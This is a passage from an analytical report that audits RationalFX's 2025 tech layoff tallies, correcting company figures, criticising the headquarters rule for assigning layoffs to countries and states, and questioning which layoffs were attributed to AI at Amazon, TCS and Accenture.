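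For Microsoft's May layoffs, RationalFX used a higher number, 6,840, which is exactly 3% of 228,000. Microsoft must have had about that many employees if 9,000 people were around 4% of its workforce. RationalFX, or a source it copied, apparently turned a rounded percentage into an exact-looking count, as it had done for Intel in June. A cut that rounds to 3% at a company that large could be anywhere from 5,700 to almost 8,000 people.

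The January round may not count as a layoff, because Microsoft could replace the people it dismissed for poor performance. Companies sometimes use performance reviews to reduce their workforce, so some of the 2,000 dismissals may effectively have been layoffs. But without evidence that Microsoft eliminated those jobs, the count should exclude all 2,000, which leaves 15,000 from the May and July rounds.

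The gap between 15,000 and 19,215 therefore consists of the 2,000 performance dismissals, 840 from the percentage calculation, and 1,375 that do not come from any of the three known rounds. Those 1,375 could come from smaller rounds, in which case they belong in the count, or from state notices for people whom the large announcements already covered. The evidence for Microsoft is weaker than for Intel because it comes from press reports and RationalFX's own accounts of the rounds rather than a table of employees.

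### Verizon, Panasonic and STMicroelectronics

RationalFX lists 15,000 layoffs at Verizon, 2,000 more than the 13,000 its chief executive announced. The 15,000 may be an early press estimate that RationalFX never replaced. Verizon described the cuts as layoffs and meant to carry them out soon, so all 13,000 can be counted in 2025.

Verizon's headcount fell by 10,300 in the last quarter of 2025, so some of the 13,000 may still have been on the payroll at the end of December. The 10,300 is not a better count of the layoffs, because it also reflects resignations and hiring.

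Panasonic's entry of 10,000 comes from a worldwide plan to cut about 4% of the company's workforce. RationalFX said the plan aimed to lower costs and raise profit margins, but did not give a deadline or say how many jobs would be cut by each method. Japanese companies often shrink by offering early retirement, and the entry should exclude anyone who left that way or who leaves after 2025. Because there is no figure for either group, the entry has to stay at 10,000, though it is better read as an upper limit than as a count of layoffs.

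STMicroelectronics is the clearest case of a multi-year plan counted as a single year's layoffs. The company planned its 5,000 departures over three years. In July, RationalFX wrote that it was "unclear" how many people would go in 2025 and cited press estimates of between 2,000 and 5,000. It appears to have used the top of that range, since its Swiss total for 2025 is 5,156.

Subtracting the roughly 2,000 departures expected through attrition from the 5,000 total leaves about 3,000 job cuts, or 1,000 for 2025 if they are spread evenly over three years. The even split is a guess, but 5,000 would be wrong even if the company had completed the plan by December, because it includes attrition. The French and Italian governments, which together own 27.5% of the company, may also have slowed the cuts by pressing it to limit layoffs to 1,000 in each country. HP's multi-year plan should be counted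 the same way.

### The corrected total

| Company | RationalFX's figure | Best-supported 2025 figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 33,900 | 15,000 | −18,900 |
| Microsoft | 19,215 | 15,000 | −4,215 |
| Verizon | 15,000 | 13,000 | −2,000 |
| Panasonic | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| STMicroelectronics | about 5,000 | 1,000 | −4,000 |
| These five companies | 83,115 | 54,000 | −29,115 |
| World total | 244,851 | 215,736 | −29,115 |

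The correction lowers the world total by 12%, and Intel accounts for almost two thirds of that reduction. If RationalFX used 20,009 for Microsoft in its total, the total should fall by another 794.

Other defensible choices change the total by several thousand. Keeping RationalFX's 19,215 for Microsoft and counting all 3,000 cuts at STMicroelectronics in 2025 gives 221,951. Using 9,400 for Intel and 10,300 for Verizon gives about 207,000. Intel's accounts do not support the original entry of 33,900 under any reading.

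The corrected total happens to be close to 216,798, which is RationalFX's total without Verizon, Panasonic and Northvolt. The correction changes the number of people counted, while leaving out those three companies changes which companies count. Making both changes means removing the three companies at their corrected values, which gives 189,683.

Amazon now has the largest entry, at 19,555, if that figure is correct. The corrections to Intel, Microsoft and Verizon reduce RationalFX's American total to 145,515, which is 8% below the 2024 total instead of 8% above it. Nobody has checked the 2024 entries in the same way, so the fall is no more certain than the rise was, but RationalFX's figures no longer support the claim that layoffs by American companies increased.

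Other errors make the count too low. Intel set aside a further $265 million for severance in 2025 under its 2024 plan. At the earlier plan's average cost, that would cover about 1,700 people, and any of them who left in 2025 are missing from the 15,000. The rule for multi-year plans moves most of STMicroelectronics' cuts out of 2025, but it should also add people who left that year under plans from 2023 or 2024. RationalFX would have missed them because it collected only announcements made in 2025. Those departures could offset much of the 4,000.

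The combined entries for these five companies were 54% too high, but applying the same correction to the other 161,736 layoffs on the list would probably cut the total too far. Four of the five companies were among the seven largest on the list, and an inflated entry is more likely to end up near the top. There is also much less risk of confusing a plan, a headcount and a layoff when a small company dismisses 80 people in one afternoon.

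## Assigning layoffs to countries and states

RationalFX attributed 170,630 layoffs to companies with head offices in the United States. The figure includes jobs those companies cut in other countries. RationalFX's releases do not give the number of people who lost technology jobs in the United States.

Under the headquarters rule, RationalFX assigns all of a company's layoffs worldwide to the country of its head office. A programmer dismissed by Microsoft in Dublin counts as an American layoff, and a consultant dismissed by Accenture in Chicago counts as an Irish one. The US total of 170,630 is therefore not an accurate count of American workers laid off, because it includes the foreign staff of US companies and omits the American staff of foreign ones. The first group is probably larger, but nobody can correct for either without knowing where several hundred companies made their cuts.

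### How the American figure changed its meaning

RationalFX knew that American companies' layoffs were not all in the US, since it mentioned their cuts abroad in its July edition. But further down the same article, as Electronics Media printed it, it called the same 96,464 layoffs "job cuts in the US" and gave California's share of "all tech layoffs in the country".

The first January release has the same problem. In the copy that appears as IT Edge News' *New report* (2026), RationalFX names the United States as the country with the most layoffs and says that 170,630 people "working in 220 companies were fired". It correctly describes American companies as "responsible for" the 170,630 cuts only in the highlights further down. In the second release, RationalFX called the United States "the epicentre of the layoffs", according to African Eye Report.

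Journalists mostly repeated the earlier wording. Mzekandaba described the United States as the country with the most layoffs and left out the sentence about American companies. The Guardian Nigeria copied that version. Digital Journal used the heading "U.S. sees the most layoffs". TV360 Nigeria called the country "the hardest-hit", with 170,630 workers affected.

The mistake continued in 2026. RationalFX wrote that the year's cuts were "concentrated in the United States" in a release that IT Edge News published as *Oracle and Amazon’s AI spending spree coincides with 80,000 global tech layoffs* (2026). Network World's *Tech layoffs surpass 45,000 in early 2026* (2026) made the stronger claim that more than 30,000 layoffs were "occurring in the U.S."

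### Countries where one company makes up most of the total

In five of the ten countries in RationalFX's January ranking, a single company accounts for well over half of the layoffs.

| Country | RationalFX's total | Largest company | Its layoffs worldwide | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 5,156 | STMicroelectronics | about 5,000 | 97% |
| Ireland | 11,500 | Accenture | 11,000 | 96% |
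| Japan | 11,608 | Panasonic | 10,000 | 86% |
| Sweden | 3,718 | Northvolt | 3,053 | 82% |
| India | 19,049 | TCS | 12,000 | 63% |

Ireland's total is the most misleading. Accenture could not have laid off 11,000 people there, because it did not employ that many. Its Irish workforce was about 6,500 in 2023, according to The Irish Times' *Accenture to axe 400 jobs in Irish workforce* (2023). Accenture's *2025 Irish plc statutory accounts* put its total staff at about 779,000, so Ireland accounts for roughly 0.8% of them. The 11,000 is also a fall in global headcount over three months, according to The Irish Times' *Accenture to ‘exit’ staff who cannot be retrained for age of AI* (2025), so it may include people who resigned.

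An earlier round of layoffs suggests that few of the jobs Accenture cut in 2025 were in Ireland. In 2023 the company planned to cut 19,000 jobs worldwide, with most of the cuts expected in the United States and about 400 in Ireland, according to Eurofound's *Accenture, Internal restructuring in World* (2023). It went on to seek 1,290 redundancies in Ireland that year, according to a Reuters report on ThePrint. Those two figures are about 2% and 7% of the 19,000. If Ireland's share of the 2025 cuts was in that range, Accenture cut between 230 and 750 jobs there. This is a rough guess, since the company may have spread the later cuts differently.

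RationalFX counts Accenture as Irish because the company moved its legal base from Bermuda to Ireland in 2009, when the US government was targeting profits that companies held in tax havens. If Accenture were still based in Bermuda, Bermuda would rank among the places with the most tech layoffs in RationalFX's count.

The Irish total also leaves out layoffs in Ireland by companies based elsewhere. Meta, Microsoft, Google, Salesforce and other American companies cut jobs there in 2022 and 2023, according to the same Reuters report, and Meta's cuts were set to reduce its Irish staff by almost 30%, to 2,000. Under the headquarters rule, all of those layoffs would count as American.

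STMicroelectronics has its head office near Geneva, but it employs 11,500 people in France and 12,700 in Italy. Any cuts in those two countries count toward the Swiss total. Panasonic's 10,000 cuts come from a worldwide plan, so Japan's total includes people who worked elsewhere. India's total is probably more accurate because most of TCS's staff work in India.

RationalFX said that Intel, Amazon and Microsoft together cut more than twice as many jobs as the "total tech layoffs across Europe", which it put at 32,608. That figure covers companies with European head offices, and Accenture accounts for a third of it. The three American companies' total includes any jobs they cut at their European sites.

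### The state table

RationalFX applied the same rule within the United States. The three states below account for 84% of its American total.

| State | RationalFX's total | Largest companies | Their layoffs worldwide | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 73,499 | Intel | 33,900 | 46% |
| Washington | 42,221 | Amazon and Microsoft | 38,770 | 92% |
| New York | 26,900 | Verizon and IBM | 24,000 | 89% |

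The table uses the lower of RationalFX's two figures for Microsoft. With the higher one, Washington's share rises to 94%.

California's total can change by thousands without any change at a Californian workplace. It rose by 14,943 between Cohen's June edition and late July, from 38,352 to 53,295, and 12,120 of that increase came from a change in how RationalFX calculated Intel's worldwide cuts. Replacing Intel's entry with the better-supported figure of 15,000 would lower California's year-end total by 26%. All these totals count Intel's layoffs in Oregon, where it has large factories, as Californian.

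RationalFX's wording again suggested that the layoffs took place in these states. In July it wrote that the biggest layoffs "in the state of Washington happened at Microsoft, Amazon" and three other companies.

### Washington's total against its own layoff notices

Washington is a good test because two companies make up nearly all of its total and both filed WARN notices there in 2025. The Washington State Employment Security Department's *Worker adjustment and retraining notification (WARN) layoff and closure database* lists each notice's business location and number of affected workers. The table uses copies of the state's records from LayoffTracker's *Microsoft layoffs in 2025* and *Amazon Fresh layoffs in 2025*, and from US WARN layoff notices' *Amazon*.

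| Employer | Date the layoffs began | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 July 2025 | 1,985 |
| Microsoft | 1 August 2025 | 305 |
| Amazon Fresh, Amazon's grocery chain | 19 August 2025 | 125 |
| Microsoft | 31 August 2025 | 830 |
| Microsoft | 3 October 2025 | 40 |
| Microsoft | 7 November 2025 | 42 |
| Amazon | 26 January 2026 | 2,303 |
| Amazon | 2 February 2026 | 84 |
| Total | | 5,714 |

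RationalFX assigned 38,770 Amazon and Microsoft layoffs to Washington. The notices cover 5,714 layoffs, which is 15% of that number and 14% of RationalFX's total of 42,221 for the state. Using the better-supported figure of 15,000 for Microsoft raises the 15% only to 17%.

Notices miss small layoffs, so 5,714 may be too low, but the missing layoffs cannot explain most of the gap. Microsoft had about 54,000 employees in the Seattle region in April 2025, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft will cut nearly 2,000 jobs in Washington state*. That was about 24% of its worldwide staff. Its Washington notices cover 3,202 people, about 21% of the more than 15,000 it laid off worldwide in the May and July rounds. The two shares are close, as we would expect if the notices covered most of the local layoffs. If all 19,215 layoffs in RationalFX's entry had happened around Seattle, Microsoft would have laid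 off more than a third of its staff there.

RationalFX's figure for technology companies in Washington also exceeds the number of workers covered by the state's layoff notices for all industries. LayoffTracker's *Washington layoffs in 2025* reports notices covering 30,707 workers whose layoffs took effect that year. Many were farm workers, and Gebbers Farms alone gave notice to 3,465 people, more than Microsoft did all year. Adding the 2,387 Amazon workers whose layoffs began in 2026 brings the total to 33,094, which is still 9,127 below RationalFX's figure.

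The 5,714 is also an inexact count of the people who lost jobs in Washington in 2025. Microsoft's largest notice included 475 remote workers, some of whom may have lived in other states. Amazon announced its main cut in October, but the 2,303 employees were to leave between January and May 2026, according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Managers, Software Engineers, Scientists And Recruiters*. Counting only layoffs that began in 2025 gives a total of 3,327.

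Amazon's October round also shows where some of the other layoffs took place. The company was cutting 14,000 jobs worldwide, and GeekWire (2025) reported that the Washington filing gave the first geographic breakdown. Notices from the same day cover another 1,472 people in California and 660 in New York, according to WARNTracker's site-by-site list, *118 WARN Layoff Notices for Amazon from Feb 2001 to Jan 2026*. (It lists Washington's 2,303 people twice, so anyone adding up the rows must remove one.) RationalFX assigned all of these people to Washington, leaving the 2,132 in California and New York out of those states' totals. The three states account for 32% of the round. The remaining 9,565 people may have worked in other states, at sites too small to require a notice, or abroad.

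Local reporters can make the same mistake with a single company. KIRO 7's *Fifth consecutive month of Microsoft layoffs* (2025) put Microsoft's cuts at about 15,000 "nationwide", although GeekWire had described them as global.

In February 2026, RationalFX extended its ranking to cities and put Seattle first in the world, with more than 16,500 layoffs in just over a month. Dayanand (2026) explained in *Tech layoffs top 30,000 in 2026* that the number largely reflected cuts by companies headquartered there. Nearly all of it must come from Amazon's January round of 16,000 layoffs. Slightly more than 1,400 of those employees worked in Seattle, according to GeekWire.

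### Which questions the headquarters rule can answer

The rule is useful for finding out which companies decided to cut jobs. Amazon's managers in Seattle chose to eliminate 14,000 positions in October, and a reader comparing the strategies of American and Indian companies would want to count all of them under the United States. The rule is also practical, because companies often announce one worldwide number with no breakdown by site, and it avoids counting the same layoff twice. Even for studying company decisions, the rule fits Accenture poorly, because a legal address chosen for tax reasons doesn't show where its executives made the decision.

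Anyone studying unemployment, retraining or a local economy needs to know where the laid-off workers were employed. The Workforce Development Council of Seattle-King County used state filings to count more than 4,000 layoffs in Washington's information sector from January to mid-May 2026, which put the year ahead of 2025, according to OPB's *Washington state tech layoffs second highest in nation* (2026). The council also found that Amazon still had the most job openings of any company in the state, while Microsoft's had fallen by 46%. A company's openings in one state can be compared with its layoffs there, but not with its worldwide cuts.

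State layoff notices are too incomplete to give a total for the United States, so a writer who wants one needs a count limited to US job cuts, such as the one from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

RationalFX's figures can still be quoted if the wording makes clear that they describe companies:

| Misleading wording | Accurate wording |
|---|---|
| The United States lost 170,630 tech jobs in 2025. | RationalFX attributed 170,630 layoffs worldwide to technology companies headquartered in the United States. |
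| Seven in ten laid-off tech workers were in the United States. | US-headquartered companies accounted for 69.7% of the layoffs RationalFX counted. |
| Ireland had 11,500 tech layoffs. | RationalFX attributed 11,500 layoffs worldwide to companies headquartered in Ireland, 11,000 of them to Accenture. |
| Tech companies laid off 42,221 people in Washington State. | RationalFX attributed 42,221 layoffs worldwide to companies headquartered in Washington. Amazon and Microsoft filed 2025 notices for about 5,700 workers in the state. |

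## Deciding which layoffs to attribute to AI

RationalFX linked 69,840 layoffs to AI and automation without publishing a rule for choosing them. More than half of those layoffs were at Amazon, TCS and Accenture. None of the three explained its cuts by saying that software had taken over the work of the people who left. The chief executives of Amazon and TCS both said AI was not the reason.

A layoff is AI-attributed if a company, the press or a tracker says it is connected with AI, even if software doesn't do the work afterwards.

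### Five meanings of "due to AI"

Suppose a company has 100 customer-service agents and dismisses 20 of them. It could truthfully connect the layoff with AI in any of these situations:

| Meaning | What happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A chatbot now answers the questions the 20 agents used to answer. | Records of who handled the questions before and after |
| Expected replacement | Managers think a chatbot will be able to answer them next year. | A plan made before the layoff |
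| Funding | The company wants the agents' wages to help pay for data centres. | Money moving from payroll to AI |
| Skills | The company wants people who can build chatbots, and the 20 agents cannot. | New hires with those skills |
| Lost demand | Customers have moved to a rival's AI product, so there are fewer questions to answer. | Falling sales that customers trace to AI |

Most people who read that AI caused 69,840 layoffs will think that AI replaced those workers. Replacement is the only one of the five explanations that requires AI to be able to do the work already.

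In expected replacement, a company cuts jobs because it forecasts that AI will be able to do the work. Kathy Ross, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said many organisations were "rushing to reduce headcount before they're actually seeing the gains", in an Investor's Business Daily article that IEEE ComSoc reproduces. If the forecast is wrong, the company may have to hire for the same roles again.

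Meta's layoffs of April 2026 are a clear case of cuts made to help fund investment. Its chief people officer, Janelle Gale, told staff that the cuts would help "offset the other investments we're making". An analyst at Evercore ISI estimated that they could save $3 billion a year, about 2% of the $125 billion to $145 billion Meta planned in capital spending for 2026. A company can make cuts of this kind even if AI has never done any of its employees' work.

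A layoff over skills doesn't necessarily reduce the number of jobs, because the company may hire one new person for each one it dismisses. A company that uses no AI can still lay people off because AI has reduced demand for what it sells.

Several of these can be true of one layoff, so the compiler must also decide how many of the job cuts to attribute to AI. If a company dismisses 1,000 people and software has replaced 200 of them, the AI-attributed number could be 200 or 1,000. Without a breakdown from the employer, the compiler can only guess at the 200, so entering 1,000 is easier.

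### The rules other compilers use

Challenger, Gray & Christmas sorts announced job cuts by the reason employers give, such as AI, business closings or restructuring. By this method, it linked 54,836 of the cuts announced across all industries in 2025 to AI (Burleigh, 2026, *Despite promises that AI will create more jobs*).

The rule ties each number to something an employer said, so a company that replaces people with software without saying so adds nothing to the AI total. "AI" is also still a broad reason. In a 2026 statement that CFO Brew quoted, Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that technology companies often cited spending on AI, and that even where AI was not replacing jobs, the money for them was going to AI. His firm therefore appears to count layoffs made to fund AI as AI layoffs.

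Layoffs.fyi has a wider rule. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* includes every layoff that "the company or press attributed to AI". He names three purposes: to fund AI investment, to replace humans with AI, and to respond to disruption AI has caused in the market. These match funding, replacement and lost demand. He does not mention skills, and it is unclear whether he would count layoffs at a company that only expects AI to replace the workers.

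The larger difference is the word "press" in Lee's rule, which means a layoff can qualify if a newspaper attributes it to AI, even when the company denies it. The count can therefore include layoffs where employers hide AI's role, but also ones where a journalist is only guessing. Under both rules, readers at least know what an entry means. Each layoff on Lee's list is one that somebody has publicly blamed on AI, and anyone can follow the link to see who did.

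### What RationalFX counted

Readers have to work out RationalFX's choices from its entries. It named the ten largest in its second January release, which Africa Eye Report published.

| Companies | AI-linked layoffs | Share of 69,840 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14,000 | 20% |
| TCS | 12,000 | 17% |
| Accenture | 11,000 | 16% |
| IBM, HP, Salesforce, Duolingo, Workday, OpenText and Autodesk | 25,700 | 37% |
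| All other companies | 7,140 | 10% |

The ten named companies account for 62,700 of the layoffs attributed to AI, or 90%. The top three, Amazon, TCS and Accenture, account for 37,000, or 53%. The AI figure is therefore more concentrated than the world total, where the seven largest entries make up 49%. If RationalFX had attributed none of the top three companies' layoffs to AI, AI's share of all the layoffs it counted would fall from 28.5% to 13.4%.

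The total also jumped because of a single announcement. The October edition had 50,184 AI-linked layoffs up to 21 October. Amazon announced 14,000 cuts a week later, and they account for 71% of the increase from 21 October to the end of the year.

RationalFX seems to have judged each round of layoffs separately, at least at Amazon, where it linked 14,000 of the year's 19,555 layoffs to AI. When it linked a round to AI, it apparently counted every layoff in that round. Its AI figure includes all 12,000 cuts it listed for TCS and all 11,000 for Accenture.

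RationalFX did not consistently apply whatever rule it used to link layoffs to AI. Microsoft is the strangest omission from its January list of ten companies. According to Electronics Media, RationalFX wrote in July that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described the layoffs of more than 9,000 people as "necessary" for the company's AI transformation. That is at least as direct a link as Amazon or TCS offered. With 9,000 layoffs, Microsoft would have tied with IBM for fourth place. But Microsoft is not on the list, and Autodesk is tenth with 1,350, so RationalFX cannot have linked more than 1,350 of Microsoft's layoffs to AI. Adding the 9,000 would raise the AI figure to 78,840, or 32% of the world total.

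### Amazon's 14,000

In its first January release, which IT Edge News (2026) printed, RationalFX wrote that Amazon's memo to staff gave AI as the reason for the cuts. This is a poor summary of the memo, which is public.

Beth Galetti, Amazon's senior vice-president in charge of personnel, wrote the memo, which the company published on 28 October 2025. She presented the cuts as a continuation of earlier work to reduce bureaucracy and remove layers of management, and as a way to shift resources towards "our biggest bets". Further down, she cited AI to explain why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. She wrote that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and let companies innovate much faster, so Amazon had to be "organized more leanly" to keep up.

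Galetti gave AI as a reason to hurry, but she did not name any task that software had taken over or say that AI had made the 14,000 roles unnecessary. Computer Weekly's *Amazon links planned mass layoff to AI* (2025) nevertheless called AI a "key driver" and wrongly reported that Galetti had said the company's AI investments prompted and enabled the cuts.

The other reason to connect the cuts with AI is a memo that chief executive Andy Jassy sent in June. Jassy told staff that Amazon would need fewer people in some jobs and more in others. He wrote that it was hard to know where this would end up, but that "in the next few years" he expected efficiency gains from AI to reduce the corporate workforce. Jassy was openly describing expected replacement, but he gave no number, and he was writing about a period of years, four months before the October round.

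Two days after Galetti's memo, Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and not really financially driven either. "It's culture," he said, according to *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He argued that Amazon had grown too fast and added layers of managers who took decisions away from the people doing the work. Its workforce had grown from 798,000 at the end of 2019 to about 1.55 million by late 2025.

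The known details of the job cuts fit that account fairly well. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that they mostly affected middle managers. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 14,000 Jobs as Jassy Looks to Ease Bureaucracy* (2025) reported cuts in logistics, payments, video games and cloud computing. That is a wide spread for layoffs caused by a particular piece of software. When Galetti announced 16,000 further cuts in January 2026, she told staff that some teams had not finished the October reorganisation until then (Amazon, 2026).

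Amazon spokesperson Kelly Nantel said that AI was not the reason for "the vast majority of reductions", according to a news report reposted as TechYes' *Amazon job layoffs 2025 ai*. This implies that AI was the reason for a minority of the cuts, but Nantel gave no figure.

Outside analysts disagreed about whether AI productivity explained Amazon's layoffs. Sky Canaves of the research firm eMarketer thought Amazon was probably already getting enough productivity from AI in its corporate teams to support a large cut. Canaves said this before Amazon published its reasons, and offered no measurements in the remarks IEEE ComSoc reproduces. Gartner's *AI-Driven, Talent-Focused* (2025) took the opposite view, that Amazon was probably moving resources to its priorities and that AI productivity was not the direct cause. Fortune (2025) also considered it too simple to blame the cuts mostly on AI replacing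 workers, and noted that Amazon's "big bets" include the tens of billions of dollars it spends each year on data centres and other AI infrastructure.

That makes funding the best supported of the five meanings. Verdict (2025) made the fullest case for it, arguing that Amazon needed healthy finances to keep borrowing because it intended to spend as much as $118 billion on capital projects in 2025, more than its profits could cover. Jassy's denial of a financial motive counts against this explanation. The layoffs may have helped with funding, but they could have covered only a small part of the spending. If each of the 14,000 jobs cost $250,000 a year, which is only an assumption, eliminating them would save $3.5 billion a year, about 3% of the planned total.

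Amazon's 14,000 job cuts are best described as a reorganisation that also freed some money for AI. The evidence does not support the claim that AI replaced these workers, and nobody outside the company can say how many of the jobs would have survived if Amazon had spent less on data centres.

Galetti described 14,000 as the "overall reduction" in Amazon's corporate roles after cuts in some areas and hiring in others. Most of the affected employees also had 90 days to look for another job inside the company, so the number is not quite a count of dismissals.

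### TCS's 12,000

TCS announced on 27 July 2025 that it would cut 2% of its workforce, about 12,200 jobs, mainly in middle and senior management. Reuters (2025) reported that the company linked the cuts to a wider strategy that included large-scale use of AI. But chief executive K. Krithivasan told the Indian news site Moneycontrol that the cuts were "not because of AI giving some 20% productivity gains". He blamed a skills mismatch and said TCS had been unable to find suitable work for some employees. He also denied that the company needed fewer people.

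RationalFX softened this denial in its July edition, writing that the cuts were "not just a result of AI implementation, according to TCS CEO K. Krithivasan". The word "just" implies that he accepted AI as one of the causes. By October, the list on IEEE ComSoc's page described the positions as "becoming redundant due to AI and evolving client demands". In January, RationalFX included all 12,000 job cuts in its AI figure, although Krithivasan's explanation had not changed in a way that would justify this.

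TCS gave the same explanation when it reported its results in October. Its head of human resources, Sudeep Kunnumal, said the company had released 1% of its workforce, mostly middle and senior staff with a "skill and capability mismatch", according to TCS's *Transcript of the earnings conference call* (2025). On the same call, executives promised to make TCS the world's largest "AI-led" technology services company, but they didn't present the cuts as proof that AI was saving labour.

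TCS also kept recruiting, hiring 18,500 people in the quarter when most of these releases took place, according to The Week (2025). This fits with the company wanting different people, although its headcount still fell.

Skills is therefore the best-fitting meaning. Storyboard18's *TCS to ‘release with care’ mid-level staff* (2025) explicitly linked the layoffs to AI, describing the affected employees as people who had been unable to learn AI and other new technologies. This may not be the full explanation. TCS had given AI training to more than 550,000 employees, according to Business Today (2025), which makes it harder to see why the company could not place so many experienced people. Krishnadevan (2025), in *Indian IT’s Trust Deficit Widens as TCS Wields the Axe*, called the company's explanation "plausible on paper" but thought the layoffs exposed weaknesses in India's story about retraining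 its technology workers.

Cost probably mattered too. Chief financial officer Samir Seksaria told investors in October that "rebalancing of pyramid" had added 0.4 percentage points to the quarter's operating margin. That is about 2.6 billion rupees on the quarter's revenue. The pyramid is the mix of junior and senior staff, and having fewer senior people for each junior one makes it cheaper. Seksaria did not say how much of the gain came from the layoffs, but dismissing middle and senior staff would lower staff costs in this way.

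Layoffs might also be attributed to AI if it reduced demand for a company's services. Deccan Chronicle's *TCS To Cut Workforce By 2%, Affecting More Than 12,000 Jobs* reports that Phil Fersht, who runs the advisory firm HFS Research, said AI was undermining the industry's labour-heavy business model and forcing large providers to adjust their workforces to protect margins and compete on price. The article also gave reasons for the industry's trouble that were unrelated to AI, including inflation and uncertainty about US trade policy, which had made clients put off spending. If AI were forcing such cuts across the industry, TCS's competitors should have made them too, but Zerodha, an Indian brokerage, pointed out that Infosys, HCLTech and Tech Mahindra had not dismissed people on anything like this scale.

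Like Panasonic's entry, the 12,000 is a plan. It covered the financial year from April 2025 to March 2026, according to Business Today (2025). By early October TCS had released about 6,000 people, and it released about 1,800 more between October and December, according to The Free Press Journal's *TCS Let Go 30,000 Employees In Last 6 Months*. (The 30,000 in that headline is the fall in headcount over two quarters.)

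| TCS in 2025 | July to September | October to December | Both quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People released under the plan | about 6,000 | about 1,800 | about 7,800 |
| Fall in headcount | 19,755 | 11,151 | 30,906 |

The best figure for 2025 is therefore about 7,800. It leaves out people TCS dismissed under its usual rules on poor performance and time spent between projects, because the company did not publish that number. TCS later said the layoffs were complete and had affected 2% of its workforce, according to Business Today's *Why did TCS lose 23,000 staffers?* (2026), so the rest of the 12,000 presumably left in early 2026. Using 7,800 would lower the corrected world total from 215,736 to 211,536.

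### Accenture's 11,000

RationalFX wrote that "more than 11,000 employees were made redundant at Accenture", but the number is a fall in headcount. Gulf News' *Accenture cuts 11K jobs in global AI restructuring* says Accenture had about 791,000 employees at the end of May 2025 and 779,000 at the end of August. The press reported the difference as "more than 11,000".

A different starting date gives a very different figure. InsiderPH's *Accenture job cuts hit 22,000 in 2025* (2025) compared August with February, when the company had 801,099 employees, and reported almost 22,000 "job cuts". Both subtractions are correct, but they measure net changes in headcount rather than layoffs. If one in ten of Accenture's employees resigned or retired each year, nearly 20,000 would leave every three months. The company could then shrink by 11,000 without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer than 9,000 people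 in the quarter. Accenture's actual resignation and hiring rates may be quite different, but at a company this large, the number of people resigning or being hired easily exceeds 11,000.

Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, told analysts in September 2025 that the company was "exiting on a compressed timeline" employees for whom "reskilling, based on our experience, is not a viable path". She described retraining as the main strategy, these dismissals as its second part, and finding savings in Accenture's own operations, "including through AI", as its third.

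Sweet's remarks support the skills explanation for the people she was describing. They also contain a hint of replacement, since she expected AI to make some of Accenture's own operations more efficient, but she did not say how many jobs that would affect. According to Fortune (2025), she expected the company's total headcount to grow in 2026, so she was not presenting AI as a way to employ fewer people overall.

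The number of people she was describing is unknown. The programme was to cost $865 million over six months, but that amount included charges for selling two businesses as well as severance, so it can't be used to work out the number of dismissals. The company also faced pressures other than AI. The Irish Times reported that corporate demand for consulting was sluggish and that the US government was spending less on it.

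A careful compiler could list Accenture as a company that dismissed people for lacking skills it wanted for AI work, and leave the number blank, as Layoffs.fyi does when the size of a round is unknown. Entering 11,000 counts everyone who left and was not replaced that summer as laid off because of AI, including people who retired or took a better job.

### Whether companies overstate or understate AI's role

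RationalFX gave AI a larger role in the layoffs at Amazon and TCS than management did. Whether that was a mistake depends partly on how much one trusts executives' explanations of their own layoffs, and there are good arguments that they may overstate or understate AI's role.

Critics who think companies exaggerate call the practice "AI washing". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that many companies are heavily overstaffed and now have a "silver bullet excuse" in AI, according to the Investor's Business Daily article. On this view, blaming AI lets an executive avoid admitting to careless hiring during the pandemic and makes a retreat look like progress. (Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and people in that position have their own reasons to prefer that the public blame managers.)

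The payments company Block is the usual example of investors rewarding a company for attributing layoffs to AI. In February 2026 it announced that it would cut about 4,000 jobs, 40% of its workforce, and chief executive Jack Dorsey attributed the cuts to new "intelligence tools". The shares rose by more than 20%, but Block published its quarterly results at the same time, so investors may have been reacting to those as well. Pinterest's shares fell after it announced AI-focused layoffs in January, and Meta's slipped on the day of its April announcement. Investors evidently do not reward every company that mentions AI, though executives may still hope they will. Tavis, a professor of human capital management at New York University, thought that companies were copying one another because looking aggressive about AI mattered to them.

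Companies may understate AI's role in layoffs because admitting it can make remaining employees worry about their own jobs and draw attention from public officials. Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell said in October 2025 that the Fed was watching AI-related layoffs "very carefully". In December, the Office of Rep. Foushee (2025), a member of the US Congress, listed Amazon and Accenture among companies with significant layoffs linked to AI restructuring. These incentives make Jassy's statements look suspicious. He predicted in June that AI would shrink Amazon's corporate workforce, but said in October that AI was not the reason for the cuts.

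TCS also has a commercial motive, because it sells its employees' labour to other companies. If Krithivasan said that AI let his staff do the same work with a fifth fewer people, clients would ask for lower prices. He denied that AI had produced "some 20% productivity gains", but he would have reason to deny it whether or not it was true.

Almost any statement about AI serves somebody's interest, so motives alone are not enough to decide whether a layoff should be attributed to AI. Specific claims are more useful. If a company names the software, the tasks it took over and the number of people who used to do them, employees and customers can contradict it. Amazon, TCS and Accenture made no claims this specific.

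A survey that did not rely on companies' public explanations suggests a limited role for AI. In October 2025, Goldman Sachs's investment bankers reported that 11% of their corporate clients were cutting staff because of AI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted. Among technology, media and telecommunications companies, the share was about a third. This should not be compared with RationalFX's 28.5%, though the figures are close, because Goldman counted companies and RationalFX counted jobs. A company that replaced 20 of its 10,000 employees with AI would still count in the survey as cutting staff because of AI.

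The dispute over AI washing, or blaming AI for ordinary cuts, also matters less to RationalFX's figure than it might seem. The largest entries are from Amazon and TCS, which together laid off 26,000 people and played down AI's role instead of crediting it. They may have been concealing that role, but RationalFX published no evidence of this, and suspicion alone cannot show that AI caused all 14,000 cuts at Amazon or all 12,000 at TCS.

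## Checking the seven smaller AI entries

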